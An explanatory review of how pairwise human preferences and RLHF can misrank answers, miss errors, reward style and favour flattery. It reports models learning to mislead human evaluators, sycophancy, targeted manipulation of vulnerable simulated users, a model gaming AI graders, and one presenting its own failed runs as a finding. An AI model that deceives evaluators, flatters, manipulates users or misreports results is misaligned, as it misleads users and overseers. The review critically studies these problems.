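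The 79% alone can't establish that there are several legitimate cultural points of view, though Chua and colleagues interpret it as evidence of them. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The study does show that picking a single winner discards answers that most people would have been happy with. A developer who trains a model to avoid every losing answer may be removing good ones.

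### How pooled choices can hide serious harm to a few

Reward models are usually trained without information about who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users have wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for university. A chatbot trained on everyone's choices learns to mention the grants less, so poorer students miss information they need.

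Suppose 80 of 100 students are well off and 20 are poor. One answer explains the grant and the other gives tips on essays. The hypothetical numbers below show how much each answer is worth to a student, from 0 to 10.

| | Grant answer | Essay answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each well-off student | 5 | 6 |
| Value to each poor student | 10 | 0 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of choices | 20% | 80% |

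The essay answer wins 80% of comparisons even though the grant answer is worth more on average, because each student has one vote regardless of how much they gain or lose. Well-off students each gain one point from the essay answer, while poor students each lose ten.

More data of the same kind can't correct this. If the poor students had valued the answers at 6 and 5 instead of 10 and 0, they would have made the same choices, and the essay answer really would have been better on average (5.8 against 5.2). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

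They also prove what the standard method recovers instead. If every pair of answers is equally likely to appear and there is unlimited data, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average win rate,

W(a) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ P(a beats b)

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 answers. The reason is that the fitting process matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it.

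With more than two answers, this rule can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B gets the highest reward although most people prefer A. Without C, A would have come first. The order therefore depends partly on which bad answers happen to be in the dataset.

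One advantage of giving every person one vote is that a small group with extreme preferences can't outweigh everyone else, as it could if values were added up. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when hidden context affects all answers in the same random way, the ranking by average win rate matches the ranking by average value. Passing moods and slips of attention may fit this condition reasonably well, but a need that only some people have does not.

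The theorem is only a guide to real training, because developers don't usually draw answers with equal probability. Most answers come from the model they are training, so some kinds appear far more often than others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested uneven sampling in a simulation of a robot pushing a cube, with a program as the judge. The best-fitting order differed from the order by average win rate in 107 of 153 conditions. Uneven sampling changes which answers benefit, but it gives the reward model no information about how much each choice matters to the person making it.

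A prompt can also reveal some of the hidden context. If a student writes that their family can't afford tuition, the reward model can learn that students who say this want to hear about grants. The problem remains for students who don't mention money, perhaps because they don't know that grants exist.

### What developers can do about it

The cheapest improvement is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to detect someone choosing almost at random but too few to detect small differences in consistency. For a person who makes the same choice 80% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Combining everyone's repeats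 would show more precisely which kinds of prompt produce unstable choices.

Another option is a statistical model that allows for differences in reliability, for example

P(annotator k prefers A) = s(c_k × (r_A − r_B))

where r is an answer's reward, s is the function that turns a difference into a probability, and c_k measures how closely annotator k follows the rewards. Someone who chooses at random gets a c_k near 0 and has little influence on the result. This works well for carelessness. But the model still assumes one set of rewards for everyone, so it may treat the 20 poor students as unreliable because they keep disagreeing with the other 80. A repeat test would reveal the mistake, since they would choose the grant answer every time.

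Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that a reward model can recover an annotator's preferences if it assumes the right rule for how that person chooses. If it assumes the wrong rule, the resulting language model can be badly adapted, and they expect this to cause trouble when annotators have diverse viewpoints. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a more flexible noise model can't by itself distinguish a person with no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording. The two cases need different remedies, such as discarding the label in the first and rewriting the question in the second.

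Reporting results by group would expose the problem in the grant example, because every poor student prefers the answer that loses overall. But researchers have to know which differences matter and record them. If they had asked about age and gender but not income, the two groups of students would have remained mixed together. Small groups also give imprecise results. And because people within a group disagree, a separate average for each country can hide minorities just as an overall average does.

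Reward models can also represent disagreement directly. The model that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose gives each answer a range of possible values, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. A developer can treat a wide range as a sign that some hidden difference may matter, and train the chatbot to favour answers whose value is acceptable even near the bottom of the range.

The test used Anthropic's data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate at predicting which answer people found more helpful, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The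 improvement depended on using the bottom of the range, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of the prompts when it used the average.

This is useful evidence that a reward model can detect a conflict nobody has labelled. But the conflict was unusually clear because the workers had been answering two different questions, and the researchers tested only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. The method also can't show whether a disagreement reflects someone's education or their taste in headings, because the comparisons don't contain that information.

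Developers can also learn each person's preferences separately. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model on all the PRISM feedback together and another that also adjusted to each participant. When participants saw one answer from each of four models, they chose the individually adjusted version 31.8% of the time, the version trained only on pooled feedback 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a version that was only given a description of the user 17.7%.

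Most of the improvement therefore came from pooled feedback, and adjusting to the individual added little. One explanation is that the participants' tastes overlapped a lot. For instance, participants tended to choose longer answers, and both trained versions wrote longer answers than the original. Another is that PRISM had only about 45 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn how one person's preferences differ from other people's. The averages can't show whether a few participants with unusual needs benefited much more than the rest.

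## Do annotators choose the correct answer?

When a question has only one correct answer, researchers can check annotators' choices against it, unlike choices about length or tone, on which people may reasonably disagree. The most encouraging results come from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), which used five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions with known answers. Remeli and Hardt removed any multiple-choice options, so that between 10 and 27 language models had to write out their answers. A judge without access to the known answers then compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the judge's choices into a ranking.

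On four of the benchmarks, this ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and it put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, it put 20% of pairs in the wrong order.

The judges were AI models, mainly OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, and Remeli and Hardt asked them which answer was more likely to be correct. Arena's voters are people who pick the answer they prefer. The study therefore shows that comparisons can recover accuracy when judges are asked about correctness, but it doesn't show that people's votes do.

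### How a ranking can be right when many choices rest on style

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. To see why the ranking could still be accurate, suppose model X answers a share x of the questions correctly and model Y a share y. When only one answer is correct, the judge picks it with probability c. The other comparisons make up a share u of the total, and X wins a share q of them. X's lead over Y, as a share of all comparisons, is then

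(2c − 1)(x − y) + u(2q − 1)

The first part depends on accuracy, and the second depends on everything else, including style. If neither model's style has a consistent advantage, q is 0.5 and the second part is zero, no matter how many choices annotators base on style.

Suppose X is right on 70% of questions and Y on 50%, their mistakes are unrelated, and c is 90%. If style made no difference, X would win 58% of comparisons and Y 42%. Y would overtake X only if annotators preferred its style in about two-thirds of the comparisons where both answers are right or both are wrong. But if Y were right on 68% of questions, winning 52% of those comparisons would be enough. Remeli and Hardt left out models that were within one percentage point of another in accuracy, where the less accurate model is most likely to win more comparisons, although they report that this made little difference to the correlations.

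Style can also be a clue to accuracy. Some models repeat themselves after their final answer, and these answers were more often wrong. In an experiment with 500 pairs, adding repeated text to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no clear effect when only one answer was correct. A judge that penalises repetition will therefore tend to favour the more accurate models, even when it can't tell which answer is right.

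Repetition would stop being a clue that a model is inaccurate if a developer trained the model not to repeat itself. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had trained to win comparisons.

### When training rewards approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that kind of training with two small models. One received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The other wrote short programs.

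People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, one at a time and without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
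|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. In the first experiment, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing when they judged outputs from the model after RLHF.

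After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. With only ten students, however, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

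### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. During RLHF, the reading model saw only about the first tenth of an average passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

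Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference.

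Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that real evaluators also have limited information. That is a fair reason to restrict what the reward model sees, but not to hide the passage from the model that answers the question.

The replication covered one of the three experiments and involved no human evaluators. In the programming experiment, the training code cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training.

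The original study is still good evidence that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model has learned from a poor reward, but weak evidence about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large it would be. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models on Anthropic's preference data. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, fell by 25% on average. But most of the fall came when the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, before any training on comparisons between preferred and rejected ones. The result therefore suggests a problem with the answers in that dataset more than with comparison as a method.

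### Confidence and length

People may miss errors because an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by telling language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

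| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so their three rates could easily have come out in a different order. They also had a hypothesis to test, so they weren't neutral judges. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by chance, and it suggests that crowdworkers missed many errors despite the instruction to check.

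Other crowdworkers saw two outputs at a time and scored each for overall quality from 1 to 5, without having to choose between them. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be partly because better answers also sound more confident. In a separate set of outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Longer answers scored higher until they became repetitive.

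A bad first impression of an answer can also affect how people judge its factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in an answer when it was paired with the wrong prompt, although the mismatch did not affect whether its claims were true.

Asking annotators to look for specific errors before giving an overall verdict can help. Crowdworkers who did this gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors they found. This gives more weight to the errors annotators notice, but it doesn't account for errors they miss.

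### How style control works

Arena tries to remove the influence of style after the votes are in, with a method called style control. Remeli and Hardt describe a version with four features based on Arena's: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula is

P(A wins) = s(η_A − η_B + w × d)

Here η_A and η_B are the strengths of the two models, d is how much longer A's answer is, w is the effect of length on voters, and s turns the total into a probability. The method estimates w and the strengths together from all the votes. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if all answers were equally long.

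Suppose X beats Y 66% of the time when its answer is longer by a certain amount, and 44% of the time when its answer is shorter by the same amount. If X writes the longer answer in 90% of comparisons, it wins about 64% of the time. The formula estimates that X would win about 55% of the time if the answers were the same length.

This works only if each model's answers vary in length. If X always wrote 300 words and Y always wrote 200, no one could tell from the votes whether X won because its answers were longer or for some other reason. The basic formula also assumes that length has the same effect on every voter and every prompt, although people may want more detail in a travel plan than in the answer to an arithmetic problem.

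The most doubtful assumption is that length has no value of its own. If longer answers win because they include a necessary safety warning, the correction removes credit they deserve. The correction also adjusts for only four features, and confidence isn't one of them, so a model that states its mistakes confidently can keep its advantage. The corrected ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, but people could still prefer a wrong answer.

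Controlling for style made little difference to Remeli and Hardt's rankings, but their judges were AI models looking for correct answers. Human voters choosing what they like may respond more strongly to style.

### Expertise and time

Even a skilled annotator needs enough time to check an answer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is far too much to read in that time. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained with RLHF. The answers that counted as correct came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The study didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so it can't show how much a longer limit or more expert evaluators would have helped.

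Running code helps only if the tests are good. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the benchmark's verdicts (0.49). Their correlation with the two simplest benchmark tests was 0.59. The evaluators seem to have agreed partly because they checked the same easy cases and missed the same difficult ones.

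Specialists can find problems that a quick reading would miss. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about it. The article looked acceptable, but it had so many problems with style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

Epoch later graded AI models on its own work, using lists of the requirements an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader comparing two such reports might well prefer the one with the striking finding, unless they knew enough to check the experiment's setup.

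Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. This shows that a model can lead a general measure and still fall short of what specialists expect from an employee. It isn't a direct test of pairwise comparison, because Epoch's index doesn't use human preferences, and the tasks came from a single organisation.

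The same gap appeared on 91 office tasks from Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

### When models know more than their annotators

As models take on harder questions, annotators may find the correct answer harder to recognise, which would push c in the earlier formula towards 50%. If c drops from 90% to 55% in the example where X is right on 70% of questions and Y on 50%, X's lead from accuracy shrinks from 16 points to 2. Y could then overtake X by winning just over 52% of the comparisons where both answers are right or both are wrong. If wrong answers are more convincing than correct ones, c falls below 50% and X loses votes by being more accurate.

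A judge can rank models better than chance without knowing the answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered 4.9% of the questions correctly, yet its comparisons put 80% of model pairs in the right order. When it marked each answer as right or wrong instead, it ordered 62% of the pairs correctly. Remeli and Hardt found the same advantage for comparison with three of the four weak judges they tested. With o3, a much stronger judge, marking each answer separately worked about as well as comparison.

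People who can't answer a question themselves may also be able to tell which model is generally more reliable, though nobody has shown this for human annotators. Even if they can, knowing which model is more accurate on average does little to help a user who needs a particular answer to be right.

### Known answers, automatic tests and AI help

The simplest remedy is to give annotators a correct answer to compare with. Experts who scored answers this way in *Judge's Verdict* agreed closely. But someone has to supply the reference answer, and even one written by a person may have faults. Hosking and colleagues included human-written summaries, product descriptions and guides among the outputs they tested. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of these texts, more than for any of the four models, and gave them no better scores overall. The crowdworkers may have been wrong about some of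 those errors.

A computer can often check programs and mathematics, and a persuasive explanation won't help a wrong answer pass. The quality of the check still matters. In their main programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as the reward and got programs that fooled people, whereas rewarding programs for passing the full set of tests made them more accurate. Most of a chatbot's work, such as writing a story, has no such test. Even a program that passes every test may be hard to maintain or not do what the customer wanted.

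AI models can also help people evaluate answers. Wen and colleagues list several approaches, including breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer and having two models debate it. They note that researchers have rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. This worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

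An AI assistant may also have blind spots that a model can learn to exploit. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one user's impression, but developers who rely on AI graders should test whether their models do this.

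AI help is probably safest when people can check it. If an assistant finds an input that makes a program fail, the annotator can run the program on that input. If it points to a sentence in a source that contradicts the answer, the annotator can read that sentence in a few seconds. An assistant that only says which answer is better gives the annotator nothing to check. The study of community conversations showed that people often adopt an AI's suggestions.

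## When does the preferred answer fail the goal the system is meant to serve?

A person comparing two answers can check every fact, know which answer they prefer, and still choose the one that serves the system's goal less well. Their choice may conflict with their own later benefit, someone else's interests, or the developer's written principles. A student may prefer a finished essay to comments on their own draft, and learn less from it. A landlord may prefer the more threatening of two letters to a tenant, who has no say in the choice. An annotator who enjoys sarcasm may pick a mocking reply even though the developer's guidelines ask for respect.

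### Advice that people like

The best-studied conflict between what users like in the moment and what benefits them later is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on people discussing personal disputes, and the 2026 version in *Science* added a third.

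The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' replies supported the poster in 51% of cases on average. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

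These models are now old, and newer ones may flatter less. But the experiments also tested how people react to flattery, which doesn't depend on how often current models flatter. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

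| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Would ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own past dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

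Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. A warm style made no clear difference to these judgements. Participants rated a reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

No group received a neutral reply, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. They measured people's intentions but didn't track whether they later made peace. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt no need to apologise may have been right.

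Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these results are not pairwise choices either. People who saw flattery and criticism side by side might notice the flattery and distrust it, but evidence from actual comparisons suggests that they don't always. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

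### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that unintentionally made the model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

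The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their use of the product. These results were good, as were those of most automatic tests, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

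The user test could not have been an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that learns to win approval will look better on a test of approval. The testers' unease was statistically weaker evidence, but it came from people comparing the model with a written account of how it should behave.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction may catch flattery that becomes tiresome after a week, but it won't necessarily catch flattery that people continue to enjoy. In the experiments, the participants who received sycophantic advice were more willing to seek advice again.

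### People who are not in the conversation

Only one side of a dispute rates the chatbot. When participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical chatbot reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

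More votes from users can't correct this, because the other person in a quarrel, like the tenant who receives a threatening letter, doesn't appear in the data. In the earlier example about university grants, poorer students were outvoted, but they were among the people choosing.

Hired annotators gain nothing from the letter, so they are freer than users to take the tenant's side. Whether they do depends on what they are asked. An annotator told to choose the more helpful reply may reasonably take that to mean helpful to the landlord. With separate labels for helpfulness and harm, like Anthropic's, annotators can at least record that the two differ, but someone still has to decide how much harm to the tenant outweighs the help to the landlord.

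### How much is left to the annotator?

Written principles meant to settle such conflicts can themselves conflict. If a user complains of a headache, "take an aspirin" is more directly helpful, but "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who have to apply general laws to cases the laws don't settle. It calls the freedom annotators have in such cases "alignment discretion" and proposes a way to measure it.

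They took 21 principles from a project that had collected them from the public, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer better followed each principle, or whether neither did. Each pair then falls into one of three groups:

- In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, at least two principles favour different answers.
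- If no principle favours either answer, the principles are indifferent and give the annotator no guidance.

An annotator who chooses against a consensus is using discretion arbitrarily, in the researchers' terms. Conflicts show which principles an annotator puts first. To summarise them, the researchers give each principle c a weight w_c, fitted so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = s(w_c − w_c′)

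This is the same Bradley-Terry formula, applied to principles instead of models. The difference between two annotators is then the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite orders.

The researchers applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in only about 15% to 20% of pairs. When they conflicted in Anthropic's data, annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. That order makes sense for comparisons about harm but may not hold for ordinary requests.

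The table gives further results for Anthropic's data. Its last column shows how often each judge ranked two principles in the opposite order from the human annotators.

| Judge | Chose against a consensus | Opposite order to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Two reward models trained on the data | 21.8% and 22.9% | 14.3% and 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF | 66.1% and 67.3% | 69.0% and 71.2% |
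| Mistral 7B, before and after RLHF | 8.0% and 9.1% | 39.1% and 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |

The 28.9% rate of disagreement with the consensus doesn't justify comparing current practice to a "kangaroo court", as Buyl and colleagues do. Nobody had given these annotators the 21 principles, so they weren't breaking any rules. A consensus can also consist of one principle that slightly favours an answer while the other 20 favour neither, and GPT-4o alone judged which answer each principle favoured. The annotators matched the consensus 71% of the time, which is more often than Anthropic's own researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other, though on a different sample. Some of the apparent arbitrariness is probably ordinary disagreement about what counts as harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate of disagreement with the consensus was only 14.4%.

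The reward models learnt the annotators' priorities fairly well, but RLHF didn't bring either language model closer to those priorities. Buyl and colleagues see this as a sign that human priorities get lost in training. A simpler explanation may be that they measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two answers, whereas RLHF trains it to write answers. A model could learn to write less harmful replies without becoming a better judge of other models' replies.

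### Why optimisation widens a gap

Training can turn a slight preference among annotators into something a model does nearly all the time. As explained earlier, RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, τ × D, for moving away from the original model. With the standard measure of D, the best possible result for two kinds of answer, A and B, is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / τ)

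Suppose A flatters the user and B is candid, and annotators prefer flattery 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of 0.405. If the original model flatters users in 20% of its answers, the trained model will do so at these rates:

| Penalty weight τ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With a weak penalty, the model flatters users in 94% of its answers, even though annotators chose the answer without flattery 40% of the time. The reward model in this example predicts the annotators perfectly. The excess flattery arises because training maximizes reward rather than reproducing the mix of answers that annotators preferred.

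Errors in the reward model add another problem, known as over-optimisation. The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human labels at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

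The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of D, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more training labels delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not produce a better gold score for the same distance from the original model.

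These experiments show how far a proxy can drift from the labels it learnt from, but not how far those labels are from the goal, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. A developer who collects more comparisons will get a reward model that better predicts what annotators prefer, including any preference for flattery.

Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that with direct preference optimisation and similar methods, quality rose and then fell, often before the language model had completed one pass through the training data.

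Training a model to win approval can also teach it to target the few people whose approval is easiest to win. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on clicks from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learnt to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it happens with real people.

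### Are preferences the right standard?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences were the wrong target from the start. In their view, people often form preferences by weighing values and reasons, and a choice records only the result. Some values may not fit on a common scale, so a person torn between honesty and loyalty may have no complete ranking for a reward model to learn. Preferences also depend on the situation and change over time.

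Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects should be able to agree on. A tutor's role, for example, is to help students learn. Students' choices are good evidence of whether an explanation was clear, but a tutor who always hands over finished essays fails in that role even if students like it.

The opposing view is that any standard other than people's own choices lets someone else decide what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person, but he meant the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded hostile ones such as malice. Another economist, Robert Sugden, gives more weight to actual choices in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He distrusts attempts to work out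 what people would want if they reasoned better, because whoever does this can easily substitute their own opinions.

Sugden's worry applies to the research on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues took their standard for who was in the wrong from a Reddit forum. They acknowledge that it may reflect the norms of a particular population, although they got similar results with crowdworkers' judgements. Someone who has just had a painful argument may want comfort and know that they are getting it, so a developer who insists on criticism in that case is overruling an informed adult.

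Many participants didn't know this, however, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If someone asks for an honest opinion, mistakes flattery for one and rates it highly, their rating conflicts with their request. Giving them a candid answer is therefore not very paternalistic, because they asked for one.

The argument from autonomy is also weaker for annotators' labels than for users' choices. Users who pick a blunt chatbot for themselves exercise autonomy, but most users have no choice when a developer trains a model for everyone on the answers a few dozen annotators preferred to strangers' questions. Letting users adjust the model's manner would respect their autonomy more directly. That wouldn't protect the tenant, but respecting the landlord's autonomy doesn't require helping the landlord threaten other people.

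Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should last over time, survive changes of wording, predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes. A lasting taste for flattery could meet all four criteria, so testing whether preferences are stable won't resolve the dispute.

### Rubrics and written specifications

Developers who want a standard other than preference can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should do and how many points each item earns. For advice about a quarrel, a rubric might give 3 points for considering the other person's view and 2 for kindness. A cold answer that considers both sides would score 3 and beat a kind but one-sided answer, which would score 2. If the two weights were swapped, the kind answer would win. Whoever applies the rubric has less discretion than an annotator who picks the better answer, because its author has already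 made the difficult decision about how much each quality should count.

Rubrics and preferences can also be used together. Arena reported in October 2026 that it had trained image generators on both rubric scores and 5 million pairwise votes. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. Because that leaderboard is based on votes, the result shows that rubrics can help a model win votes but doesn't show that they make it serve any other goal.

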